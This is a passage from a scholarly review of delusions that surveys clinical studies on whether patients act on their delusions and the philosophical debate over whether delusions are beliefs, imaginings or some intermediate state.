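The support is limited, however. All these associations depend on patients' own accounts of what they had done, and none appeared when informants described the behavior. When the interviewers asked the patients the same questions again three to five days later, the associations with fear, sadness and anxiety remained, the one with looking for evidence disappeared, and the one with the hypothetical objection was no longer statistically significant.

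Buchanan's thesis connects these findings with a proposal by the philosopher Colin McGinn, who argued that a belief and a desire lead to action only when something prompts the person. He called such prompts "noticings". A man may believe that drinking is ruining his health and want to stop, yet do nothing until the police catch him driving drunk. Similarly, a patient may hold a frightening delusion for months and act on it only when something seems to confirm it. This could explain why a patient acts one week and not the next, but it remains a conjecture because the interviewers did not record what happened just before each action.

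### Staying safe from persecutors

Researchers who asked specifically about self-protection found the highest rates. In *Acting on persecutory delusions*, Freeman, Garety and colleagues (2007) asked 100 patients with persecutory delusions about safety behaviors, which are actions meant to reduce a perceived threat. Ninety-six had used them in the past month, and more distressed patients used them more. The researchers found no association between safety behaviors and negative symptoms, so weak motivation does not seem to have affected their use much.

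Schönig, Lincoln and Krkovic (2026), in *Safety behaviors maintain persecutory ideation in individuals with psychotic disorders*, found nearly the same rate in Hamburg, where 59 of 64 participants had used a safety behavior in the previous month. The researchers recruited through outpatient clinics, social services and online announcements as well as hospitals. Participants needed only a raised level of persecutory thinking, though, so some may not have had a full delusion.

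An observer could easily miss this kind of action. The questionnaire used in the Hamburg study covers avoiding public transport, carrying a weapon, making oneself less visible and calling the police. It also covers being friendly to a suspected persecutor to win sympathy, and thinking hard about going to one place while going to another to mislead supposed mind readers. Some behaviour that seems to contradict a delusion may therefore be guided by it. Bleuler's patient who said a heartfelt goodbye to her tormentor may have been trying to keep a dangerous person friendly. The man at the kiosk is harder to explain this way, because buying an ice cream would not help him appease the CIA.

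Schönig and colleagues also had participants answer questions on a smartphone up to ten times a day for a week. When a participant's persecutory thoughts were stronger than usual at one prompt, that participant tended to report more safety behavior at the next, about 78 minutes later on average. The effect was small, but it is better evidence that persecutory thoughts guide action than a patient's recollection of the past month, because the thoughts came before the behavior. More safety behavior at one prompt also predicted stronger persecutory thoughts at the next. Freeman and colleagues had suggested that this happens because someone who never goes out for fear of attack never learns that going out is safe.

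### Costly action and gentle inaction

Some people act on their delusions, with terrible consequences. In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten, who believed that the Tories were persecuting him and wanted to murder him, shot and killed the private secretary of the Conservative prime minister Robert Peel, apparently mistaking him for Peel. Buchanan also cites the case of a Polish laborer who cut off his penis, explaining that his body was taking the form of a woman's. Schreber had a very similar conviction, but as far as we know he only wore jewelry and looked at himself in a mirror.

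People with the Capgras delusion differ just as widely in whether they act on it. Some husbands live peacefully with the supposed impostor, yet one woman attacked her mother because she believed that her mother turned into a local woman she disliked whenever she put on her glasses. The content of the delusions cannot explain this difference, since in both cases the patient believes that someone else has taken a relative's place.

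It is difficult to say how common either response is. Förstl, Almeida and colleagues (1991), in *Psychiatric, neurological and medical aspects of misidentification syndromes*, reviewed 260 published cases of delusions in which people mistake the identity of a person or place. The patient had a Capgras delusion about other people in 174 of these cases, and the reports mention violence in 46 of the 260 (18 percent). But doctors are more likely to notice and publish a case in which somebody gets hurt. *Dangerous Delusions?* (1993), an article on professional negligence, argues that this bias could explain the whole apparent link between misidentification and violence. Calkam, Igoumenou and Bell (2025), in *Delusional Misidentification Syndromes and Violent Offending*, found 16 detailed reports of severe violence. Thirteen involved the Capgras delusion, and homicide was the most common outcome.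 Because they were looking for violent cases, their review shows that people sometimes act on the delusion with severe violence, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

Cases in which a delusion leads to no harm are puzzling, so philosophers retell them. But a person who causes no trouble may never come to a psychiatrist's attention.

Even when a person with delusions is violent, the delusion may not be the reason. Junginger and colleagues (1998), in *Delusions and Symptom-Consistent Violence*, interviewed 54 inpatients in Louisiana, 40 of whom reported being violent while delusional. Two raters judged how likely it was that a delusion had motivated each incident, and on average they thought it probably had not. But 16 of the 40 patients had at least one incident that was probably or definitely due to a delusion, and in seven cases the violence was extreme and definitely due to a delusion.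 *When severe violence becomes a script*, a paper on mothers with psychosis who kill their children, cites later research by Coid, Ullrich and others in which persecutory delusions predicted violence through anger. It also emphasizes that most people with schizophrenia are never violent.

Violence is a poor measure of how often people act on delusions. Wessely and colleagues found that patients whose behavior fitted their delusions were no more likely than others to have been violent, according to informants. Most of what patients did was less visible than violence, which may be why psychiatrists had thought they rarely acted on their delusions.

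### Schizophrenia and delusional disorder

If double bookkeeping is characteristic of schizophrenia, people with schizophrenia might be expected to act on their delusions less often than people with delusional disorder. Rossi Grauenfels and colleagues write that, unlike people with delusional disorder, many people with schizophrenia do not look for proof of their delusions and often do not act on them.

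The surveys give little support to the claim about action. Two-thirds of Patel's patients, all of whom had schizophrenia, had acted on their delusions. Appelbaum and colleagues found that delusions in schizophrenia scored higher than those in other conditions on conviction, preoccupation and how far they pervaded the patient's life, but found no significant difference between diagnoses in acting on delusions. However, they grouped delusional disorder with several other psychoses, so they could have missed a difference specific to it. *Critical Issues in the Management of Agitation, Aggression, and End-of-Life* (2023), a review of delusional disorder, describes a high risk of aggression in older patients, especially those with persecutory delusions, but aggression is only one way of acting on a delusion.

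The claim about evidence has more support. Buchanan and colleagues asked patients whether they had looked for information that might confirm or refute their main delusion. Only 22 of the 78 who answered had done so, and most patients in the Maudsley sample had schizophrenia. A person with schizophrenia can apparently act on a delusion without trying to check it, as did the man who stored his "toxic" tap water in special containers. A fair test would ask matched groups with the two diagnoses the same questions about action and evidence.

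### Acute illness and hospital samples

Bleuler and the later researchers may both have been right about the patients they saw. Buchanan quotes the psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis, who observed in 1941 that patients often fail to act on delusions that are fleeting or chronic. Lewis thought such inaction was unusual early in an illness or in its acute stages: "a patient will then act on his beliefs violently or in terror". Many of Bleuler's patients had been ill for years, whereas Wessely and colleagues asked about the month surrounding an acute admission. Parnas and colleagues also contrast acute and stable patients. Researchers could test this explanation by following the same patients from an acute episode into a stable period and counting how often they act on their delusions in each.

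Samples of newly admitted patients probably overstate how often people with delusions act on them, because hospitals tend to admit people who have done something alarming. A man who thinks he is the emperor but goes to work every day is unlikely to be in such a sample. Wessely and colleagues argue that their rates may be too low, since informants do not see everything. The rates could be too low for the patients in the study and still too high for people with delusions in general. The Hamburg results suggest that self-protection is common outside hospital too, but everyone in that study had persecutory thoughts, which are the kind people act on most.

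Even allowing generously for these biases, the rates are too high for delusions to be generally inert. Bortolotti and Miyazono call the idea that they are inert implausible, and point out that people have changed jobs, moved to another city and lost contact with their families because of delusions. The rates are still compatible with a more modest claim, that many people do much less about a delusion than they would about an ordinary belief with the same content. None of these studies tested that claim, because none included people who had ordinary grounds for thinking that someone was following or poisoning them.

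The surveys also provide very little evidence about how often patients act against their delusions, because interviewers asked only about actions the delusions had prompted. If the man in the hospital had refused one cup of tea and then gladly eaten every meal for a month, the interviewers would have recorded him as acting on his delusion.

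## Does failure to act show that a delusion is not a belief?

Delusions in general do affect action, but some patients plainly do not act on theirs. Parnas and colleagues describe a patient who said that CIA agents were waiting outside the hospital to kill him, and then went out to a kiosk for an ice cream. His case is one of the hardest to explain. If beliefs guide action, he seems not to have believed what he said. Philosophers who think that delusions are beliefs have several answers, each of which has to explain his behavior.

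### The argument from action guidance

Dutta (2025), in *Delusions Are Beliefs (Just Not the Kind You Thought)*, takes the argument from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, who is herself a doxasticist. It has two premises:

1. A mental state is a belief only if it guides action in the relevant circumstances.
2. Some delusions do not guide action in the relevant circumstances.
3. Therefore, some delusions are not beliefs.

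The man with the ice cream seems to fit the second premise. A chance to go outside is a relevant circumstance for someone who believes that killers are waiting there, and he went out. By the first premise, he did not believe that the agents were there to kill him, however sincerely he said so.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a doxasticist who holds that all delusions are beliefs has to reject one of them. The first premise comes from theories of what a belief is, and the second comes from clinical observation. Miyazono and Bortolotti note that functionalism, representationalism and dispositionalism all require the first premise. Representationalists hold that a belief is a mental representation that plays the belief-role. Dispositionalists hold that believing something means being disposed to act, think and feel in ways that fit it. On all three theories, each individual belief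 has to play the belief-role.

Marga Reimer has objected that delusions can be very unusual and still be beliefs, just as penguins are very unusual birds. Bayne (2010), in *Delusions as Doxastic States*, replies that this misses the point of the argument, which is that delusions lack something essential to belief. Someone who denies that delusions are beliefs could compare them instead to whales, which look like fish but are not. Which comparison is right depends on whether guiding action is essential to belief or only typical of it, which further examples of unusual cases cannot settle.

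Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to delusions that fail to guide action. Miyazono and Bortolotti cite a man who was convinced that he had a second head, which belonged to his wife's gynecologist. He attacked it with an axe, then tried to shoot it and ended up in hospital with gunshot wounds. His actions are hard to explain unless he believed the head was there. Porcher concludes that the argument can show at most that doxasticism does not cover every delusion, and that it does not show that another account covers them all. Many philosophers on both sides accept that some delusions are beliefs and others are not. Noordhof, in *Doxasticism and Delusion*, calls positions that allow exceptions "weak doxasticism" and "weak non-doxasticism".

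A single delusion may also guide action at some times and not at others. Bayne mentions a patient with the Capgras delusion who took his parents for impostors when he saw them but readily recognized them on the telephone. In such a case, it may be a mistake to ask whether "the delusion" is a belief without specifying a time.

### The case for doxasticism

Miyazono and Bortolotti give several initial reasons for thinking that delusions are beliefs. One is that patients assert their delusions sincerely, which people do not usually do with things they are only imagining. Patients also tend to regard their delusions as beliefs. A woman known as LA-O, who had anosognosia (denial of illness), insisted that her left hand was not hers. Miyazono and Bortolotti are sure that, if asked, she would say that she believed this, not that she was just imagining it.

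Doxasticism also makes it easy to tell delusions apart from other symptoms. A hallucination is a perceptual state, such as hearing a voice, whereas a delusion is something the person believes. People with jargon aphasia say strange things because their language is impaired, but LA-O's language was fine and what she thought was strange. People with obsessive thoughts about germs are more aware than people with delusions that their thoughts are strange, which suggests that they do not really believe they are contaminated. Doxasticism also helps explain why a delusion is a sign of illness. If LA-O had only imagined that her hand belonged to somebody else, that would not by itself suggest she was ill, because healthy people imagine odder things.

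Miyazono and Bortolotti also support doxasticism by pointing out that psychiatrists call delusions beliefs, but psychiatrists may simply be using the definition in their manuals. Patients' descriptions of their own states are limited evidence, because someone who mistook an imagining for a belief would also call it a belief. The contrasts with hallucination and aphasia show that the person endorses the delusional thought, but they don't settle whether endorsing it amounts to believing it.

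Sincere assertion is the strongest reason to count a delusion as a belief, partly because speaking is a form of action. The CIA patient's delusion guided at least one thing he did, which was telling people about it. An account of his delusion needs to explain why it affected what he said but not where he went.

### Judging belief by words or by deeds

In *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions*, Rose, Buckwalter and Turri (2014) tested whether the first premise is part of what people ordinarily mean by "belief", using five online experiments with participants in the United States.

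In the first experiment, 121 people read about Don, who suffers a brain injury in a car accident and afterwards tells his friends, family and doctors that an impostor has replaced his wife, Katherine. In one version of the story, Don still eats and goes to the movies with her and sleeps in the same bed. In the other, he refuses to do any of this. Some participants then judged whether Don *believes* that Katherine is an impostor, and others judged whether he *thinks* so "at least on some level". Between 90 and 100 percent of each group said yes, and Don's conduct made no significant difference to their answers.

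The second experiment, with 202 people, varied how often Don made the claim. In every version he went on living with Katherine as before, but he called her an impostor either once or every day. Each participant rated one statement on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Don says it once | Don says it every day |
|---|---|---|
| Don believes that Katherine is an impostor | −0.76 | +1.54 |
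| Don thinks that Katherine is an impostor | +0.19 | +1.50 |
| Don believes that Katherine is his wife | +0.88 | −0.35 |
| Don thinks that Katherine is his wife | +1.40 | +0.68 |

When Don said every day that Katherine was an impostor, participants judged his beliefs mainly by his words. But they also considered his conduct, since on average they agreed both that he thought she was an impostor and that he thought she was his wife. Different people had rated the two statements, which could have explained why both got agreement. In a third experiment the same people rated both, and the 27 who rated what Don *thinks* again agreed on average with each (+1.63 for the impostor and +0.70 for the wife).

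In the fourth experiment, 137 people could choose imagination as an alternative to belief. Ninety percent said that Don "at least on some level thinks" that Katherine is an impostor, rather than that he is "just imagining" it. When the choice was between "actually believes" and "just imagines", 63 percent chose belief, still a clear majority, but more than a third preferred to describe a standard case of Capgras delusion as imagination.

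The last experiment compared a man with a delusional disorder to a man with a passion for mystery novels, each of whom tells his boss that the boss is a foreign spy. Participants took about 11 seconds to judge either man's belief. People generally take longer to classify unusual examples of a category, so Rose and colleagues take the similar times as a sign that people do not find delusions to be unusual examples of belief.

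In *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, Rose, Machery and colleagues then presented Don's story to 5,788 people in 22 countries, in 17 languages. Overall, 91 percent said Don believed Katherine was an impostor when he refused to live with her, and 80 percent said so when he went on living with her. In the second version, participants in Iran were evenly divided, and the share in Guangzhou, China, who attributed the belief to Don was not clearly above half. The team propose that people everywhere consider sincere assertions first, and look at conduct only when someone has asserted nothing or may not be sincere.

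This rule is probably too strict. Conduct made a significant difference at 16 of the 26 sites, and in Guangzhou it lowered the share who ascribed belief by 34 percentage points. In the earlier American experiment, participants also relied on Don's conduct when he had called Katherine an impostor only once, although nothing in the story suggested that he was insincere. A better summary would be that repeated assertion usually outweighs conduct in people's judgments.

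These results count heavily against the first premise if it is meant to express the everyday concept of belief. They count for much less if it is part of a theory about the mental state itself, because people can agree on how to use a word and still be wrong about what it refers to. Don is also an easier case than the man in the hospital, because having dinner with a supposed impostor is strange but not dangerous like walking towards people who intend to kill you. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with the case of the CIA agents and the ice cream.

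### Belief without motivation

The best-known doxasticist reply is that a patient may believe a delusion but lack the motivation to act on it. Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie made this reply in 2005, and Bortolotti has developed it in detail. Doxasticists can therefore accept that beliefs guide action and still deny that inaction shows a lack of belief.

Like Miyazono and Bortolotti, Porcher lists several things besides avolition, depression and fear of being committed to hospital that can keep people with schizophrenia from acting. Flat affect, a loss of emotional response, can make a goal seem not worth the trouble. Some people enjoy things as much as anyone else at the time but are less motivated by the prospect of enjoyment. Those who have lost confidence in themselves may doubt that they could carry out a plan. People with schizophrenia may also be isolated, with nobody around who shares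 the delusion and would encourage them to act on it.

Miyazono and Bortolotti add that the person's conviction may fluctuate, which makes their goals unstable. This fits poorly with the rest of the list, because if a man fails to act because his conviction has faded, he may not believe the delusion at that moment, as opponents of doxasticism say.

Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*, develops this worry into a strong objection to the whole reply. Suppose I believe that the plans for your surprise party are going well. I won't say so in front of you, but I am still disposed to say so, and your presence *excuses* my silence. A man who made a vow of silence twenty years ago, however, may by now have lost any disposition to say what he believes. The vow *explains* his silence, but it does not show that he still has the disposition. For a dispositionalist, then, a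 patient's lack of motivation can rescue the claim that the patient believes the delusion only if it works as your presence does, by holding back a disposition the patient still has.

Tumulty doubts that it always works like this. In schizophrenia, motivational problems sometimes result from cognitive ones, such as difficulty in seeing a benefit as important or keeping it in mind. A man with the Capgras delusion might be certain that his wife is in danger and lack the motivation to look for her. But he might also fail to look because he does not hold on to the idea that she is missing long enough to conclude that she is in danger. In that case he is unmotivated because he does not fully believe that she has gone, and his lack of motivation does not excuse his failure to look. Fear of hospital is also a limited excuse, since a man who really believed that someone had kidnapped his wife would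 presumably risk a temporary stay in hospital to get her back.

Patients fail to do some things that take hardly any motivation. Tumulty points to Buchanan and colleagues' interviews, in which patients heard hypothetical objections to their delusions. Of 79 patients, only one explained the objection away consistently with the delusion, as a believer might be expected to do. The patients were already talking about the delusion, so explaining the objection away would have taken only a sentence or two.

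The motivational reply also implies that patients with more severe negative symptoms should act on their delusions less, other things being equal, but Freeman and colleagues did not find this for safety behaviors. There is little evidence that low motivation accounts for most of the inaction, though it surely keeps some patients from acting.

Dutta accepts that the reply is plausible for inaction but argues that it fails for contrary action. Bleuler's patients who said they were an emperor and a pope helped to manure the fields, and anyone with the energy for that has the energy to act more like a pope. Lack of energy also can't explain why the man at the kiosk went out, since he only had to stay indoors to protect himself. Nor can fear of being sent to hospital, because he was already in one.

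A doxasticist could still appeal to what the man wanted rather than to how strongly he was motivated. Someone who did not care whether he lived, as a severely depressed person may not, could believe that killers were outside and go out anyway. That would explain the man's calm. But the published case does not say that he was depressed or indifferent to death, so this is only a possible explanation.

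### Beliefs that healthy people ignore

Another reply is that people without delusions often fail to act on their beliefs too. According to *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions* (Bongiorno, 2021), Bortolotti compares each way in which delusions fall short of rationality with a similar failing in an ordinary belief. For example, many people say that sex without a condom can lead to HIV infection but admit that they do not use condoms, and everyone still agrees that these people believe in the risk. Bortolotti concludes that a patient's failure to act on a delusion does not by itself rule out calling it a belief. *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions* (Bortolotti, 2011) describes her position as modest. Her position concerns the everyday notion of belief rather than how belief works in the mind or brain.

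The comparison does show that the first premise is too strong. If a belief had to guide action on every relevant occasion, hardly anyone would believe that smoking is dangerous. An opponent of doxasticism can retreat to a weaker premise, that a belief must guide action often enough, or when the stakes are high and acting is easy. The delusion of the man with the ice cream still fails this requirement, since he said that people were waiting outside to kill him and the temptation was only an ice cream. In the infection case, by contrast, the risk from a single encounter is uncertain, the harm is years away, and the temptation is strong.

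Reimer offers a closer comparison to double bookkeeping. A philosopher who argues that nobody knows anything will still say that she knows where her car keys are. Like the patient, she sincerely asserts something that her daily life seems to contradict, and it seems wrong to deny that she believes it. Bayne finds an important difference in how the two respond to the conflict. If someone reminds the philosopher of her theory, she sees the problem and tries to solve it, perhaps by distinguishing a strict sense of "know" from a loose one. Patients tend not to see any conflict, and Bayne suggests that the delusion may be lifting when a patient starts to worry about one.

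His contrast is too sharp for some of the patients Stephensen and colleagues interviewed, who knew that their two realities did not match but remained certain of both. It does seem to fit the man at the kiosk, who is described as apparently undisturbed. A philosopher who believed in the CIA agents as firmly as she believes in skepticism would at least have to explain why the ice cream was worth it.

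Bongiorno raises a different objection. The comparison may entitle us to call delusions beliefs, but it does not explain why they fail to guide action. The condom case has a familiar explanation, which is that desire at the time outweighs a distant risk. Nobody has found an equally familiar explanation for walking past assassins to a kiosk.

### Beliefs that malfunction

Miyazono and Bortolotti suggest that a delusion that fails to guide action might still be a belief, just as a kidney that fails to filter waste from the blood is still a kidney. They appeal to teleo-functionalism, which defines mental states by what they are *supposed* to do rather than what they actually do. On a simple version of this view, a thing is supposed to do whatever natural selection favored its ancestors for doing.

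To say what beliefs are supposed to do, they draw on the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who called a belief a "map of neighbouring space by which we steer". We need maps to be accurate, and we steer by acting, so beliefs have the functions of representing the world accurately and guiding action. A state could have both functions without performing either.

Miyazono and Bortolotti themselves raise the obvious difficulty that natural selection, which shaped kidneys, could not have shaped one man's conviction about the CIA. They therefore assign the functions to the mechanisms that produce beliefs and the mechanisms that use them. A delusion has the functions of a belief if it comes from the mechanisms that produce ordinary beliefs and goes to the mechanisms that use them, even if some of those mechanisms are faulty.

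The evidence about how delusions are produced is fairly good. People with the Capgras delusion show a reduced skin response to faces, a sign that familiar faces no longer stir the usual feelings. The delusion may be a way of making sense of this experience. In schizophrenia, abnormal dopamine signaling may make trivial events seem important, and delusions may arise as explanations of that apparent importance. If these theories are right, delusions come from the same mechanism that turns anyone's experience into belief, whether or not that mechanism is working properly.

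The argument from action guidance, however, is about use, and Miyazono and Bortolotti present no comparable evidence about use. They acknowledge that both processes need more research before anyone can reach a definite conclusion. Their account shows how a delusion that does not guide action could be a belief, but not that any particular delusion is one.

The man with the ice cream illustrates the problem. He relied on beliefs about where the kiosk was and what it sold, so the mechanisms that use his beliefs were working well enough to get him there. A diseased kidney filters blood badly in general, but his failure was confined to one topic. Perhaps his delusion about the agents reached the mechanisms that control action and something blocked it there, in which case it is a malfunctioning belief. Or perhaps it never reached them, in which case it may not be a belief by this account's own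 standard. He would behave the same way at the kiosk in both cases.

One objection is that we could never recognize a belief that did not behave like one. Miyazono and Bortolotti answer that a room still has a temperature even when a broken thermometer makes it hard to tell what it is. That is a fair answer to someone who claims that such beliefs are impossible. But we can check the temperature with another thermometer, and it is not clear how else we could check whether the man in the hospital believes his delusion.

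In *A new defence of doxasticism about delusions*, Clutton also gives up the usual conditions on belief, but appeals to conscious experience instead of biological function. This account may fit the Copenhagen patient who compared a delusion to the truth that gravity exists, but it fits other patients less well. Porcher quotes the mathematician John Nash, who told an interviewer that his delusions were "kind of like a dream", and argues that double bookkeeping often feels quite unlike ordinary believing. The CIA patient's experience is unknown, because the case report describes only what he said and did.

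### Dutta's two compartments

Dutta's own solution is that the patient holds two contradictory beliefs in different ways. A belief is in the *explicit* compartment if the person is disposed to endorse it and defend it in argument. It is in the *implicit* compartment if the person is disposed to treat it as true when acting without reflection. A belief can be in both compartments, or one can contain a belief and the other its opposite.

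Ordinary people hold contradictory beliefs too. Dutta borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that a nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis never noticed the contradiction because he never had all three beliefs in mind together. Dutta also describes a zoo visitor who comes face to face with a tiger behind glass. She sincerely says that she is in no danger but is still afraid, because she explicitly believes she is safe while implicitly believing the tiger is dangerous.

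With two compartments and two opposite beliefs, there are four possible combinations. Applied to the hospital, they come out as follows.

| Implicit belief | Explicit belief | What the man would say and do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are outside | Agents are outside | Says that they are there and stays in |
| No agents are outside | Agents are outside | Says that they are there and goes out for an ice cream |
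| Agents are outside | No agents are outside | Says that nobody is there but feels uneasy about going out |
| No agents are outside | No agents are outside | Says that nobody is there and goes out |

The second row is double bookkeeping. Dutta can therefore hold that the delusion is a belief and that the man acted on a different belief. His account deals directly with contrary action, which the motivational reply could not do. It also fits the judgment of Rose and colleagues' participants that Don thought Katherine was both an impostor and his wife.

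### Explanation or redescription?

Dutta defines one compartment by what people say and defend, and the other by how they act without reflection. He does not claim that the compartments correspond to separate parts of the brain. Defining them by behavior makes it easy to fit the account to the man at the kiosk, perhaps too easy. The account explains that he went out because he implicitly believed that no agents were there, but we infer that belief from the fact that he went out. Sass's account of two books has the same problem, and renaming the books does not solve it.

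The account does not explain why the delusion is explicit and the accurate belief implicit in double bookkeeping. Dutta's description of the two compartments suggests the opposite arrangement. He argues that explicit beliefs are more sensitive to evidence and that implicit ones are quick, emotional and slow to change. This fits the woman at the zoo, whose explicit belief is the accurate one, and his example of a man with a fear of spiders, who accepts in therapy that they are not deadly but goes on screaming and running away until he has practiced being near them.

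Dutta allows for this by calling the compartments "leaky". Beliefs can pass between them, and people can argue for beliefs that they did not form from evidence. In his example, Robert, a young man in the early stages of schizophrenia, comes to believe implicitly that the FBI is following him, because this makes sense of his constant unease. But Dutta leaves it to future work to explain how Robert's belief would become explicit. He would also have to explain how the implicit belief could then disappear, so that Robert insists that the FBI is after him but acts unconcerned.

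Still, the account can be tested, because it distinguishes between reflective and unreflective action. If Dutta is right, a patient with a delusion in the explicit compartment should behave differently when he stops to think. A nurse could ask the CIA patient, as he was leaving, whether it was safe to go out. If he hesitated or turned back, that would support the account. If he said that the agents would certainly shoot him and then went to the kiosk anyway, that would count against it, because it would be hard to claim that he was acting without reflection.

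Existing cases give the account mixed support. Bleuler's patients who trusted their doctors to post letters accusing those same doctors fit it rather well, because writing an accusation takes thought, while handing over a letter can be a habit. The patients who claimed to be kings and emperors are harder to explain, because they had years to reflect on their rank and went on doing menial work. Even buying an ice cream is less automatic than jumping back from a tiger, because the man had to decide to go, take some money and walk out of the building.

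Researchers could also test for the implicit belief without relying on where the patient goes. A man who implicitly believes that nobody is outside should show no bodily signs of fear, such as a racing heart, as he approaches the door. If he did show them, some part of him would be treating the agents as real, and his beliefs would not be as neatly compartmentalized as the table suggests.

Bongiorno describes a related idea, that a person's beliefs are stored in separate fragments that become active in different situations. This could explain more than Dutta's version if researchers could say which situations activate which fragment. It also implies that people should feel pressure to revise contradictory beliefs when both are active at once. Many of the Copenhagen patients were aware of both realities at the same time and felt no need to give up either, so the separation between their two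 sets of beliefs cannot depend on their being unaware of one.

Bayne also suggests that the delusional belief may come and go with the situation. If the CIA patient stopped believing in the agents whenever he wanted an ice cream and started again when he got back to the ward, he would never hold both beliefs at once, so we would not need to suppose that he kept them in separate compartments. Someone could have tested this by asking him at the kiosk where the agents were.

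### Whether the answer matters

Bayne suspects that the ordinary concept of belief may be too vague to settle many of these cases. Two philosophers could agree about everything the man was disposed to say, do and feel, and still disagree about whether his state was an odd belief or just something like a belief. Their disagreement would be about how to use the word "belief". Bayne suggests that the delusion's actual effects are what matter for many purposes.

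He also describes another view of belief, on which the question matters more. On this view, to believe something is to be committed to its truth, and a sincere assertion expresses that commitment. Someone who believes something false, or believes two things that contradict each other, makes a mistake that someone who only imagines these things does not. It is therefore fair to ask the CIA patient how he could go out for an ice cream if he believes that the agents are waiting, but not if he was only imagining them.

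The question may also matter for treatment. Dutta suggests that if delusions are beliefs, therapies that help patients examine and revise their thinking should work better, but if delusions are more like imaginings, it may help more to train patients to tell imagination from reality. Bayne and Pacherie take the success of cognitive behavioral therapy as evidence that delusions are beliefs. Tumulty objects that this begs the question. A therapist may well get good results by treating a patient as a believer, but we can't tell from the results alone what kind of state the therapy has changed.

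## If a delusion is not an ordinary belief, what else could it be?

If the man who went out for an ice cream did not believe that CIA agents were waiting to kill him, that would explain why he left the building, but not why he said, apparently sincerely, that they were. Anti-doxasticists therefore have to explain what state he was in and why it led him to say this. Their explanation also has to allow for the many patients who do act on their delusions.

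### Imaginings that pass for beliefs

The philosopher Gregory Currie suggests in *Imagination, Delusion and Hallucinations* (2000) that people with delusions may be mistaking what they imagine for beliefs. In the view he has developed with several colleagues, a man with the Capgras delusion imagines that an impostor has replaced his wife, and mistakenly believes *that he believes* it.

The relevant kind of imagining, which Noordhof calls cognitive imagining in *Delusion and Non-Doxasticism*, has the same sort of content as a belief and doesn't require a mental image. Someone coming home late at night, for example, may imagine that a man is lurking nearby without picturing him.

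Currie explains how a patient could make this mistake by drawing on the psychologist Chris Frith, who argued that a loss of the sense of agency is central to schizophrenia. People can usually tell that they are producing what they imagine. A patient who cannot tell may feel that the thought comes from the world, as when he sees rain and concludes that it is raining. He then asserts the delusion sincerely because he thinks he believes it.

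The account also explains why patients may not act on their delusions. People can imagine something while believing the opposite, and they feel no pressure to give up either. What they imagine can frighten them without making them act. A nervous passenger may imagine the plane crashing and still stay in her seat. If the CIA patient was only imagining the agents, he could still believe the street was safe and go out for an ice cream.

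The view that delusions are imaginings fits much less well with patients who seriously harm themselves or others by acting on their delusions. *What are delusions?* (López-Silva, Núñez de Prado-Gordillo and Fernández-Castro) mentions a patient with the Capgras delusion who decapitated his stepfather while trying to find the batteries in his head, and several people with delusions of superhuman strength who came to harm by acting on them. It is hard to see how merely imagining something could lead anyone to do this. Many patients also give reasons for their delusions and try to convince other people of them, which people don't usually do with things they imagine.

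Currie can answer that these patients do believe their delusions, since he claims only that some delusions are imaginings. Bortolotti raises the possibility that an imagining might turn into a belief over time. These replies protect the account but make it less useful. If the only sign that an imagining has become a belief is that the patient has started to act on it, the change does not explain why he started.

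The patient's belief about himself causes more trouble. Noordhof points out that if I believe that I believe an impostor has replaced my wife, I should be worried about her and wonder whether the impostor means me harm. People rely on what they take themselves to believe when they decide what to do. Currie explains the husband's inaction by denying that he believes the delusion, but the husband's belief that he believes it ought to affect his actions in much the same way. The blog post *Imagination and delusion* goes further and argues that taking oneself to believe something normally makes it so, apart from exceptions such as self-deception. Currie himself accepted that a patient who believes that he believes the delusion is likely to end up believing it.

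The same difficulty affects Currie's explanation of why contradictions don't bother patients. The husband also believes that the woman is his wife, and presumably knows that he does. He should therefore think that he holds two contradictory beliefs, even if one of them is really an imagining. Frankle similarly argues that false beliefs about one's own beliefs could produce unpleasant dissonance. Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie also ask why a patient who confuses imagining with believing does so for only a few of his imaginings. If he has lost the sense of producing his own thoughts, he should mistake ordinary daydreams for beliefs too.

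G. Lynn Stephens and George Graham think the state underlying a delusion could be a belief, an imagining, a hunch or even an empty utterance. It becomes a delusion when the person identifies with it, clings to it despite strong considerations against it, and lacks insight into it and into the harm of maintaining it. This account covers both patients who act on their delusions and patients who don't, but we cannot tell which to expect until we know the underlying state.

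### Bimagination

Andy Egan places delusions halfway between belief and imagination and calls the state "bimagination". He argues that the features that make up the role of belief can occur separately. For example, a state could originate as imaginings do and guide behavior as beliefs do, or respond to evidence like one and affect feelings like the other. He thinks delusions are too isolated and resistant to evidence to be typical beliefs, but not isolated or resistant enough to be typical imaginings.

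Appelbaum and colleagues found no relationship between how sure patients were of a delusion and whether they acted on it, which is some evidence that conviction and action can occur separately.

A patient asserts what he bimagines because the state resembles a belief in that respect, but he acts on it less reliably than he would on a belief because the state is more like an imagining in how it guides action. This describes the CIA patient accurately, but only because we already know what he did. If he had barricaded himself in his room and denied that anything was wrong, Egan could have described his state as a different mixture of belief and imagining.

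Porcher (2018), in *The Doxastic Status of Delusion and the Limits of Folk Psychology*, finds the proposal ad hoc. If every mixture of features can be a new kind of attitude, we might as well call delusion a kind of attitude, with whatever features it has, or give the Capgras and Cotard delusions a kind each. Noordhof objects that nobody has worked out how bimagining something affects a person's emotions, or when it interacts with beliefs. Without those details, we cannot use bimagination to predict anything.

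Irregular behavior is not enough to show that a new kind of mental state exists. Noordhof retells the philosopher Amy Kind's example of someone whose partner has just died, who hears a noise in the next room and briefly thinks it is the partner. We would say that the belief has not sunk in yet, not that the bereaved person only half imagines the death. Egan's argument so far shows only that the mixture of features he describes is possible. He could strengthen his case by showing that the same mixture recurs in many patients, so that finding some of the features in a new patient would let us predict the others.

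### Acceptance and two levels of mind

Keith Frankish suggests that some delusions are *acceptances*, which are consciously adopted policies of treating a claim as true. What a person accepts may differ from what their conduct shows they believe. For example, a defense lawyer can accept that her client is innocent, and treat him as innocent in everything she says and plans for the trial, whatever she privately thinks.

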